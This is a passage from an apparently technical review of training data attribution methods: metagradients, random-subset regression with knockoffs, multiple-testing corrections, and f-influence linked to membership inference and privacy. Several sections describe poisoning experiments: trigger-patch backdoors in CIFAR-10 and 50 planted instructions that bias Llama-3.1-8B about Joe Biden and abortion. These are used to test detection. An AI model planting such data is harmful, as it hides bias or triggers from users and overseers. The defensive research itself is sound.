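L(q; D∖zᵢ) − L(q; D) ≈ −∂L/∂wᵢ

The calculation starts from the final model and works backwards through the training updates. For each update, it reloads the model's state and the batch, adds up how the examples' weights affected the loss through that update, and passes the gradient to the previous update.

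*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient predicts the effect of removing any subset of the training data. However, each query needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than random guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%. Since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, these results don't directly show how accurate MAGIC is for a single example.

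MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to the data. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the loss. Many standard training procedures don't satisfy this. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could usually fix the problem by training for a few hundred steps first and estimating influence only for the data used afterwards. This leaves out the early data, whose removal is most likely to make matched runs diverge.

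### Removing an example from one update

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study the effect of removing an example from a particular update while everything else about the run stays fixed. They call this trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. Suppose a run ends after K updates and the example z appears in update t. Let ηₖ be the learning rate, which sets the step size, and Hₖ the Hessian of the batch loss at update k. The effect on the query q is approximately

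ηₜ · g_K(q)ᵀ (I − η_{K−1}H_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) gₜ(z)

where I is the identity matrix and the subscript on each g gives the point in training at which one calculates the gradient. Removing the example shifts the weights by ηₜgₜ(z), and each later update multiplies this shift by one of the factors in brackets.

In a model with a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each update multiplies the shift by 0.8, so about a tenth of it remains after ten updates. If the curvature is −1 instead, each update multiplies the shift by 1.1, so it grows 117-fold in 50 updates. An example's influence can therefore fade, or it can grow until matched runs are far apart.

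Wang and colleagues tested a faster approximation of this formula on a small MNIST network. They retrained the network with one example removed at a time, keeping the batch order unchanged. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, whether the example was removed from only the last epoch or from all epochs. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the same effects. Influence functions use only the final model, so they give two identical examples the same score even if one appeared early in training and the other late.

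Estimated influence can depend heavily on timing. In a 410-million-parameter language model, it was very high at the start of training, fell sharply, and then rose gradually towards the end. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), the learning rate and the trajectory's length govern the error of the approximation itself.

### Effects that disappear in the next run

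The main objection to single-run influence is that the effect may differ in the next run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Over windows of 100 updates in the larger model, the scores predicted the effects of retraining well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99.

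The rankings did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Even at 0.09, a block's effect would have the opposite sign in the other run about 47% of the time, if the effects are normally distributed around zero (this calculation is not in the paper). There is therefore little reason to expect that removing the blocks that were most harmful in one run would benefit the next.

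Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate experiment with three seeds, models trained without any worked examples solved none of 200 test problems, while models trained after random removal solved an average of 148. A type of data can therefore have a large and repeatable effect even if the effects of its individual examples change from run to run.

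Lee and colleagues also found that MAGIC failed over a full run of their smaller model. The metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per update, and after 30,518 updates nearly 45% of the scores were too large to represent as 32-bit numbers. At that rate, the metagradient would grow by a factor of at least 10⁵² over the whole run, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸. Limiting the metagradient's size kept the scores finite, but their correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for the two seeds tested. MAGIC's high accuracy in other experiments therefore doesn't guarantee that it works for long training from scratch.

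Even in a fully deterministic run, the effect of removing an example depends on how one removes it. It is reasonable to leave a gap in the batch, give the example zero weight or replace it with another example. Each choice changes the update differently, and in a sensitive network those differences could grow until the three resulting models are quite different. The effect is therefore well defined only if both the seed and the removal rule are fixed.

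Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run effects over many seeds gives the average effect. This can take much less compute than retraining. For one query in the LoRIF experiment, scoring all 1,024 training examples with MAGIC on 50 seeds would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs, while removing each example in turn would take 51,250 runs. For all 487 queries, however, MAGIC would take as much compute as about 73,000 to 122,000 runs. With either method, the experimenter can apply the paired t-test to the resulting effects, one per seed.

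### Which question suits which use

The single-run effect is the relevant one when investigating a particular model's behaviour. For instance, if an attacker may have planted an example to cause a certain answer, the investigator wants to know whether this model would have given that answer without that example. The single-run effect also matters for unlearning, which tries to turn a trained model into the one it would have been without certain data. Measuring this effect exactly requires a record of the original run's random choices and software. If that record is lost, the average effect over new seeds is only indirect evidence about the original model.

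The average effect is the relevant one for decisions about future training, because nobody knows in advance how the next run will turn out. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes this as an average treatment effect, which medical trials estimate by comparing groups of patients. A treatment can help on average and still harm some patients. Likewise, in the worked example with ρ = 0.9, the average effect is significant at p = 0.02, but removing the training example would lower the loss in about 19% of runs if the effects are normally distributed and the estimates are exact.

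Researchers should test an attribution method on the effect it is meant to predict. Comparison with retraining on other seeds could make a method look useless even if it perfectly predicts an example's effect within one run, and a method that predicts average effects perfectly could fail to predict the effect in any particular run.

In some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour determines what data it sees next, so an observation has two possible effects even within a single run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes the effect when the recorded later data are replayed from the effect when the altered model collects new data, and gives an example in which the two have opposite signs. Replay measures how an observation affected learning from the recorded data. Predicting what would happen if a live system ignored that observation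 requires letting the later data change as well.

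## Random subsets and the problem of many tests

Leave-one-out retraining is inefficient because a model trained without one example gives evidence about only that example. If each run instead trains on a random subset of the data, it belongs to the "with" arm for every example in the subset and to the "without" arm for all the others. We can then use the same runs to measure the influence of every training example on every query. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) calls this principle maximum sample reuse.

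### Thousands of models on random 70% subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this design to study why networks memorise unusual images. They trained 4,000 models on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs. Each model saw a random 70% of the training images, so with 4,000 models each image is in about 2,800 training sets and missing from about 1,200. For a training example z and a query q, they estimated

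influence = (share of models with z that classify q correctly) − (share of models without z that do)

By their reckoning, measuring leave-one-out effects directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of runs, even with a standard deviation as large as 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang used fixed criteria, not p-values, to select high-influence pairs of training and test images. A pair qualified if the estimated influence was at least 0.15, both images had the same class, and the training image's influence on itself was at least 0.25. To choose the 0.15 threshold, they ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. At 0.15, the two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. Agreement was clearly worse at thresholds near 0.1.

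A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how well this guards against chance. With 2,000 models, the standard error of an influence estimate is at most √(0.25/1,400 + 0.25/600) = 0.024, so 0.15 is more than six standard errors from zero. About 18,100 CIFAR-100 training images passed the self-influence condition, and each has 100 test images in its class, giving 1.8 million candidate pairs. If no pair had any real influence, the expected number reaching 0.15 by chance would be below 0.001, compared with up to 37 at a threshold of 0.1. The pairs that appeared in only one selection probably had real influences close to 0.15.

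In the full experiments, Feldman and Zhang found 35 high-influence pairs on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. As a check, they retrained on CIFAR-100 without any of the training images in these pairs. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the affected queries fell from 72% to 45%. This confirms that the removed images were influential as a group, but it doesn't confirm the influence in any single pair.

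### Averaging over several inclusion rates

Using random subsets of only one size can hide a training example's influence. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 by adding a small red square to some training images and giving them a wrong label, so that the model misclassified test images with the same square. Removing up to half of the training set at random did not stop the error, because enough poisoned images remained. The effect of each poisoned image showed only in smaller subsets.

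They therefore vary the inclusion rate. For each run, they draw a rate p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then include each training example independently with probability p. If U(S) is the score that a model trained on subset S gives to the answer in question, the average marginal effect (AME) of an example z is

AME(z) = E[U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)]

where the average is over the rates, over random subsets S of the other examples and over training randomness. If p could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the AME would be the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each player's contribution to a team.

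One could estimate the AME by comparing average scores with and without z at each rate. Lin and colleagues instead fit one linear regression to all the runs, with a variable for each training example. Apart from a scaling constant, the variable for z is

x = 1/p if the run includes z, and x = −1/(1 − p) if it does not

For every inclusion rate p, the average of x is p · 1/p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 0. Knowing which other examples a run includes may reveal its p, but the expected value of x stays zero, so the variables for different examples are uncorrelated. The average of x · U at rate p is the mean score with z minus the mean score without it. Averaging this difference over the rates gives the AME, and the regression coefficient is the AME divided by the variance of x.

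### Why few influential examples need few runs

An ordinary regression with 50,000 variables needs at least 50,000 runs. Lin and colleagues use the LASSO, a regression that adds a penalty for large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (U − Σ βx)² + λ Σ |β|

where the first sum is over runs and the others are over training examples. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer examples with a non-zero one. If only k of the N examples have a non-zero AME, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k log N.

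Suppose exactly one of 1,000 examples causes an error, and the error appears whenever that example is in the training set. Each training run on a random half of the data then rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Ten runs leave about one candidate, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and doubling the training set adds only one more run. Finding k influential examples takes roughly k times as many runs, and retraining noise multiplies the number further.

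The result depends on influence being sparse, which is plausible for a planted error or a very unusual query, but less so for a typical prediction that thousands of examples each support a little. The proof also allows many tiny effects if their total is small enough. The theory assumes a suitable λ, which nobody knows in advance, so in the experiments λ was chosen by cross-validation, based on how well the regression predicted runs left out of the fit.

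### Dummy examples as a measure of chance

The LASSO also gives non-zero coefficients to some examples by luck. To estimate how many, Lin and colleagues adapt a method called knockoffs, which works as follows:

1. For every real training example, create a dummy. In each run, mark the dummy as included with the same probability p as the real examples, but never put anything in the training set for it.
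2. Fit the LASSO to the real and dummy variables together, along with variables that record p.
3. For each example, calculate W = max(β, 0) − max(β′, 0), where β is its own coefficient and β′ is its dummy's.
4. For a threshold t, count the examples with W ≥ t and those with W ≤ −t. Choose the smallest t at which the second count divided by the first is at most q, the target share of false discoveries.
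5. Select the examples with W ≥ t.

A dummy can't affect the model, so its coefficient is due to chance alone. If a real example has no influence either, the two are interchangeable, and W is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of examples with W ≤ −t therefore estimates the number of false discoveries among those with W ≥ t. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that this estimate tends to be too high, because some influential examples may also have a negative W. If 40 examples have W ≥ t and two have W ≤ −t, about two of the 40, or 5%, are probably false discoveries.

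This version of the method gives only a relaxed guarantee. *Panning for Gold* (2016), which introduced this form of knockoffs, shows that, instead of the usual false discovery rate (FDR), the threshold in step 4 controls

modified FDR = E[false selections / (all selections + 1/q)] ≤ q

(The formula in Lin and colleagues' paper has the correct selections in the numerator, apparently by mistake.) The modified FDR can be much lower than the FDR when few examples are selected. At q = 0.1, a method that always selected one example and was always wrong would have a modified FDR of 1/11, or 9%, so it would satisfy the guarantee even though its FDR was 100%.

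Adding 1 to the count of negative examples in step 4 controls the ordinary FDR. According to *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), this correction is necessary when there are extremely few discoveries. But at q = 0.1 it can't select fewer than ten examples, because 1 divided by the number selected must be at most 0.1. One experiment had only five poisoned items, so the corrected method could not have selected them without also selecting at least five false positives. Lin and colleagues chose the relaxed version because it works better when few examples are influential.

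### Precision in the poisoning experiments

The queries in the main experiments were test inputs that the model misclassified because of an attack. Since the experimenters had planted the poisoned data, they could calculate precision (the share of selected items that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned items that were selected). In three datasets, an item was a whole source of data, such as one user or website. The run counts in the table are calculated from the paper's formula, M = ck log₂N, and its values of c.

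| Experiment | Items | Poisoned | Runs | Precision, LASSO alone | Precision with dummies | Recall with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, invisible changes | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 84.0% | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 88.3% | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 79.9% | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Handwritten digits, by user | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 98.9% | 100% | 78.9% |
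| CIFAR-10, red square, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 76.4% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, red square, fine-tuned | 49,970 | 20 | 15,000 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, by website, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, by user, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With dummies, precision was above 95% in every experiment. On the handwritten digits, fixing the inclusion rate at p = 0.5 instead of varying it reduced recall from 78.9% to 7.8% with the same number of runs.

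The modified FDR guarantee can't explain this precision, because the experiments set q to zero. As q approaches zero, 1/q grows without limit, and the modified FDR goes to zero however many selections are false. The signs of W give a more useful bound. At q = 0, the method selects the examples whose W is larger than the size of the most negative W. If the uninfluential examples are ordered from largest |W| to smallest, the signs of their W values are like fair coin tosses, and the method can select only the examples before the first negative one. The expected number of false selections is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

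So each query should give at most one false selection on average. In the first red-square experiment, a recall of 54.4% means about 27 correct selections, and a precision of 96.9% implies about 0.9 false ones, close to this limit. The method is weak on queries that no training example influences, because it would still select something about half of the time if the LASSO gives any non-zero coefficients. Running it on 1,000 such queries could produce up to 1,000 false selections on average.

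### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Thousands of runs take a lot of computation, so half of the experiments in the table used a shortcut called warm-starting. Lin and colleagues trained one model on all the data and then fine-tuned a copy of it on each random subset, usually for about one epoch. On CIFAR-10 this cut the time per run from 108.5 to 7.9 seconds. It also made the measurements noisier. With 20 poisoned images and about 2,500 runs, recall was 0.8% with warm-starting and 58.8% with training from scratch. Warm-starting needed six times as many runs to reach a similar recall.

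The shortcut also changes the null hypothesis, which becomes that including an example during fine-tuning makes no difference on average. The starting model has already learned from every example, so a fine-tuned copy shows what happens when it partly forgets the excluded ones. Because a few poisoned images are enough to preserve the error, Lin and colleagues used lower inclusion rates here, from 0.01 to 0.5. The subsets are still random, so the comparison with dummies remains valid, but it applies to one starting model and gives little evidence about models trained with other seeds.

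*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. It keeps a language model's weights fixed and, for each random subset, learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. The LASSO then recovers the influence of individual examples from the adjustments' effects on a query. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million training examples. Using so few subsets relies heavily on sparsity, meaning that only a few examples are influential. If k = 50 of the N training examples are influential, k log(N/k) is about 617.

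A non-zero LASSO coefficient in STRIDE does not show that an example's influence is statistically significant, for the same reason as before. In principle, one could add dummies to the random subsets, but this would test influence on the learned adjustments, which may differ from influence on retrained models.

### What "no influence" means over random subsets

The null hypothesis for a random-subset design is that adding the example makes no difference on average over the subsets and training randomness. Knockoffs need a stricter null, that the score is independent of whether the run includes the example, given p and the other examples. An example that helps with some subsets and hurts equally with others has an AME of zero but violates the stricter null.

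Neither version is equivalent to saying that removing the example from the full training set has no effect. Suppose an example has one exact copy, and the model answers the query correctly if at least one of the two is present. The leave-one-out effect is zero because the copy remains in the full set. In a random subset, the example matters whenever its copy is missing, which has probability 1 − p. The effect is 0.3 with Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets and averages 0.5 over the four rates that Lin and colleagues used.

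More copies weaken the effect in random subsets too. With ten copies in total, it falls to (1 − p)⁹, which is about 0.00002 at p = 0.7 and 0.036 averaged over the four rates. An effect can also be large in the full set but small in random subsets. If the model needs all ten of a group of examples to answer correctly, removing any one from the full set has an effect of 1, but in a 70% subset the other nine are all present only 4% of the time.

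Near-duplicates in real data can be only partial substitutes for one another. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A record's average influence on the model's loss on that same record was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with four near-duplicates. If any one near-duplicate could fully replace a record, the record's influence would have fallen to a sixteenth, the probability that all four are missing, but it fell only to about a third. The models still reproduced the text of duplicated records much more closely than that of unique ones, so low influence doesn't mean that a model has failed to memorise a text.

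The leave-one-out results for the poisoned images show the same problem. Lin and colleagues trained 39 CIFAR-10 models, each with one image left out, and the omitted images included all 20 poisoned ones. Many of the poisoned images had effects nearly as small as those of clean images, even though the 20 together caused the error.

### 135,000 tests at once

Every design that measures all pairs has a multiple testing problem. The t-test study on MNIST3 had 135,000 pairs. If none had any influence and the test worked properly, a cut-off of 0.05 would still produce about 135,000 × 0.05 = 6,750 significant results. A list of 7,000 significant pairs would therefore be little evidence that any of them has a real influence.

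The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 0.05. For 135,000 pairs, the cut-off becomes 0.00000037. Detecting a given effect with 80% power at this cut-off takes about 4.5 times as many runs as at 0.05, by the formula used earlier for separate seeds. A permutation test with ten runs per arm cannot reach this cut-off, because its smallest two-sided p-value is about 0.00001.

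The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the FDR, which allows some false positives among the discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with a limit of 0.05 · i/m. It then finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as discoveries. The next table applies both corrections to ten invented p-values.

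| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Significant | Significant |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Significant | Significant |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | Significant |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | No | Significant |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | No | Significant |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.040 | No | No |
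| 9 | 0.57 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No | No |

Six results have p-values below 0.05 before correction. Five remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Bonferroni. The third-smallest p-value slightly exceeds its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but its result is still significant because the fourth and fifth are within their limits.

Both corrections are harder to use when pairs share runs. Vary and colleagues point out that one run serves all the queries, so its noise is correlated across them. In a leave-one-out design, all the examples tested on one query also share the same full-data runs. With equal arms and separate seeds, this alone gives any two estimates for that query a correlation of 0.5. The expected number of false positives is still 6,750, but the number in a single experiment could range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

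Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between tests, although it may be stricter than necessary. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but two-sided tests on pairs that share runs may satisfy neither condition. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence but, for m tests, divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. That sum is about 2.9 for ten tests and 12.4 for 135,000. Dividing the limits by 2.9 would leave only one discovery in the table.

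Random subsets remove part of this dependence. When each example enters a run independently of the others, the estimates for two uninfluential examples on the same query are almost uncorrelated, but estimates for the same example on different queries still share their noise.

### Why selected effects are too large

Even when an effect is real, its estimate is more likely to pass a significance test if noise pushes it away from zero. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* explains that significant effects are therefore overstated on average unless the test's power is close to one.

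In the ten-seed example with separate seeds, an estimate had to be more than twice the true effect of 0.02 to be significant. With normally distributed noise, the significant estimates have an average size of about 0.055, or 2.8 times the true effect. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* notes that ignoring the signs of the estimates inflates such ratios even before the significant ones are selected. In this example, the average size of all the estimates, significant or not, is 1.2 times the true effect.

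Correcting for many tests makes the overstatement worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* found in brain-imaging research. The few estimates of this effect that passed the Bonferroni cut-off for 135,000 pairs would be about six times too large. A strict correction makes a selected influence more likely to exist but makes its measured size less reliable.

Feldman and Zhang's results also show signs of selection. With 2,000 models, they found 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs on CIFAR-100, but with 4,000 they found only 1,015. This would be expected if more pairs lie just below the threshold than just above it, because noise then moves more pairs over the threshold than under it. The bias is probably small because the threshold is many standard errors from zero.

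The simplest remedy is to select pairs using half of the runs and measure their influence using the other half. The noise that helped a pair get selected then doesn't affect its measured influence. With random subsets, this takes no extra training, and each half still includes runs with and without every example. However, an estimate from half of the runs has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as one from the full set.

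## Measuring how easily two sets of models can be told apart

Suppose that removing one training example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by one point in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. The average effect is the same, so a test of equal means can't rank the two examples. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, because removing the second will probably make no difference, but someone who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second. Panda and colleagues use this case to motivate f-influence.

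f-influence measures how easily one could tell, from a single model, whether training included the example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also compares whole distributions, but the distances it recommends are in the units of the model's output. f-influence depends on how much the two distributions overlap.

### Two error rates and a score

Suppose an observer sees one number from one trained model, such as its loss on the query, and must decide whether the model was trained with the example. The null hypothesis is that it was. The type I error rate, α, is the share of models trained with the example that the observer wrongly classifies as trained without it. The type II error rate, β, is the share of models trained without the example that the observer wrongly classifies as trained with it. The trade-off curve gives the lowest β that any decision rule can achieve at each α.

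The null hypothesis in the earlier tests was that the example has no influence. Here, no influence means both arms have the same distribution, so the observer can only guess and the curve is the straight line β = 1 − α.

If the losses in both arms are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and their means differ by δ, the best rule is a simple cut-off on the loss. The curve then depends only on μ = δ/σ, and any point on it gives

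μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. For example, if the observer makes type I errors 5% of the time and type II errors 74% of the time, μ = 1.645 − 0.643 = 1.0. Panda and colleagues call this score Gaussian influence and give it a sign to show the direction of the effect.

The curve comes from research on privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. An observer can keep both error rates at 0.07 when μ = 3, and at about 0.001 when μ = 6.

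The puzzle shows what happens when the distributions are not normal. Suppose retraining noise in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. For each example, the table gives the chance of recognising a model trained without it (1 − β) and the value of μ that the formula returns.

| Type I error rate α | Always 0.1 points: recognised | μ | One point in 1 of 10 runs: recognised | μ |
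|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 9.8% | 1.80 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 0.50 | 14.5% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 36.6% | 0.50 | 28.0% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 0.50 | 55.0% | 0.13 |

The curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every error rate. The steady effect has the same μ at every cut-off, while the rare effect's μ varies with the cut-off and is largest when the observer tolerates very few type I errors.

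### An effect size, not a test statistic

μ measures the size of an effect relative to retraining noise, so it doesn't grow with the number of runs. With n independent runs per arm, the standard error of the mean difference is σ√(2/n), and the t statistic is about

t ≈ δ / (σ√(2/n)) = μ√(n/2)

In the invented ten-seed experiment with separate seeds, μ = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. Ten runs per arm give t = 0.89 and p = 0.38. If the estimates stayed the same, 100 runs per arm would give t = 2.83 and p of about 0.005, and 500 would give t = 6.3 and p below 10⁻⁸. In all three cases μ is 0.4, so an observer who saw one model's loss could guess its arm correctly about 58% of the time.

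Ranking examples by μ therefore avoids one problem with ranking them by p-value, but an estimate of μ alone doesn't show whether an influence is real. With n runs per arm, the estimate has a standard error of about √(2/n) for small effects. For ten runs per arm that is 0.45, so an estimated μ of 0.4 is compatible with no influence.

### The link to privacy attacks

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) treats this as a test between models trained with the record and models trained without it. The attacker trains models of both kinds, fits a normal distribution to each group's losses on the record, and checks which distribution makes the target model's loss more likely. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026),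 this likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, is still the main benchmark for attacks that train such reference models.

LiRA measures an example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) describes the usual design, which trains each model on a random half of the data, like the random-subset experiments in the previous section. The other training examples therefore vary between models, whereas f-influence holds them fixed.

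Such measurements become very stable with enough runs. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) averages each example's attack success over 100,000 models and again over another 100,000, and reports a correlation of 0.9998 between the two sets of averages.

Differential privacy limits such attacks by requiring that the results of training have almost the same distribution whether or not the data include any one person's record. Dong and colleagues express this requirement with the trade-off curve. A training method is μ-private if, for every possible pair of datasets that differ in one record, telling the results apart is at least as hard as using a single draw to tell which of two normal distributions it came from, when their means differ by μ standard deviations. This is a worst-case guarantee, while Panda and colleagues measure the influence of particular examples in a particular dataset.

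A privacy guarantee therefore also limits how much influence any one example can have. Developers obtain this guarantee by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update. For 60,000 training examples, batches of 256, 15 epochs and a noise scale of 1, the limiting formula from Dong and colleagues gives μ of about 0.43 (this calculation is not in the paper). Replacing one example with another could then give an observer at most that much evidence, for any example and any query.

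### Adding up the influence of many updates

Training consists of many updates, and Panda and colleagues adapt two results on how their influences combine. The first concerns an observer who sees the outcome of every update. If update i has a Gaussian influence of at most μᵢ, whatever happened before it, the influence of the whole series is at most

√(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²)

For 10,000 updates with an influence of 0.01 each, this comes to 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

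The second result resembles the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small random quantities become approximately normal. Even if the curves for single updates have other shapes, the curve for the whole series approaches a Gaussian one. Gaussian curves with different values of μ never cross, so μ alone would be enough to rank all training examples.

This result has strict conditions. For each update, take the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome is in one arm than in the other. As the number of updates grows:

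- the averages of these logarithms, one per update, must add up to a finite number K, while the largest of them shrinks to zero;
- the averages of their squares must add up to a finite number s²;
- the averages of their absolute cubes must add up to a total that shrinks to zero.

The limiting score is then μ = 2K/s. The theorem requires that each update give only a little evidence and that none dominate. It also assumes symmetric curves, meaning that swapping the two arms leaves each curve unchanged, and it excludes updates with an outcome that is possible in one arm but impossible in the other.

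Training with added noise can satisfy these conditions because the noise makes every outcome possible in both arms. Random batches make the curves asymmetric. Dong and colleagues replace these curves with symmetric bounds, while *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves a version of the theorem that allows asymmetry.

Ordinary training adds no such noise. The current weights and the batch determine the next update, apart from rounding and other randomness in the calculation. A batch that contains the example will usually lead to weights that no batch without it could produce. An observer who knew the rest of the data and saw every set of weights could identify the arm with near certainty, so the bound on μ would be extremely large. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a Gaussian curve for ordinary training. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I*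 (2025) looks for standard curves other than the Gaussian. One of these may be needed for an example that matters a great deal in a few updates.

An observer who sees only the final loss has less information than one who sees every update, so the evidence from all the updates is only an upper limit on the evidence in the final loss. Panda and colleagues' conference poster defines Gaussian influence as such a limit, but their paper's definition requires the curve to be exactly Gaussian. If μ is a limit, two examples with the same μ can still affect the final loss differently, including the steady and rare effects in the puzzle.

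### Estimating the score without retraining

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with the example and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm instead collects many measurements from one run. For a single training example z and a query q, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data and save checkpoints along the way.
2. At each checkpoint, draw a random batch of other training examples and add z. Calculate the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's gradient, and call the average O.
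3. Draw another random batch without z and calculate the same average, O′.
4. Train an auxiliary model on all the data from different initial weights. At each of its checkpoints, calculate the average for a batch with z, and subtract it from both O and O′.
5. Try a range of cut-offs between the smallest and largest values. For each, let α be the share of "with" values at or above the cut-off and β the share of "without" values at or below it, and calculate μ.
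6. Keep the μ that is largest in size.

The dot products estimate how much one update on the batch would lower the query's loss. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that successive checkpoints are not strictly independent. They respond that using changes in the loss instead of the loss itself removes a steady downward trend, and that subtracting the auxiliary model's values removes patterns both models share as training progresses.

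These steps can reduce the correlation between checkpoints, but the checkpoints still don't come from separate retrainings. Both models are trained on the full dataset, so the algorithm never uses a model trained without z. It measures whether adding z to one more batch would change the query's loss, which is close to the "extra step" score that Nguyen and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

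The score also describes a single step. The composition result implies that the influence over 100 such steps could be up to ten times as large. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the ranking, but an f-INE score of 2 doesn't mean the losses of retrained models would be two standard deviations apart.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment tested sensitivity to data order on a subset of MNIST. Panda and colleagues trained an MLP twice, swapping only the first two images of one class between runs, and scored the influence of one of those images. Moving that image later in the order lowered its influence-function score from 8.65 to 3.42 and its TracIn score from 9.86 to 3.87. Its f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44.

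The sets of examples that f-INE selected in different runs had an overlap score of 0.938, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.736 for TRAK, an attribution method that combines compressed gradients from several models. It was 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn.

In a practical test, 20% of the MNIST training images were given wrong labels, and all the images were ranked by self-influence. On average, f-INE found 3.83% more of the wrong labels than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it found 14.04% and 10.21% more, respectively. In both cases, however, f-INE performed about as well as TracIn, which takes a similar amount of computation and only adds up gradient dot products. These results therefore don't clearly show a benefit from comparing distributions.

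The largest experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Panda and colleagues started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples for teaching models to follow instructions. They added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden, and did the same for abortion. After fine-tuning, negative responses to the test questions increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The researchers then scored every training example against ten test questions per topic, using 100 checkpoints from each of three runs.

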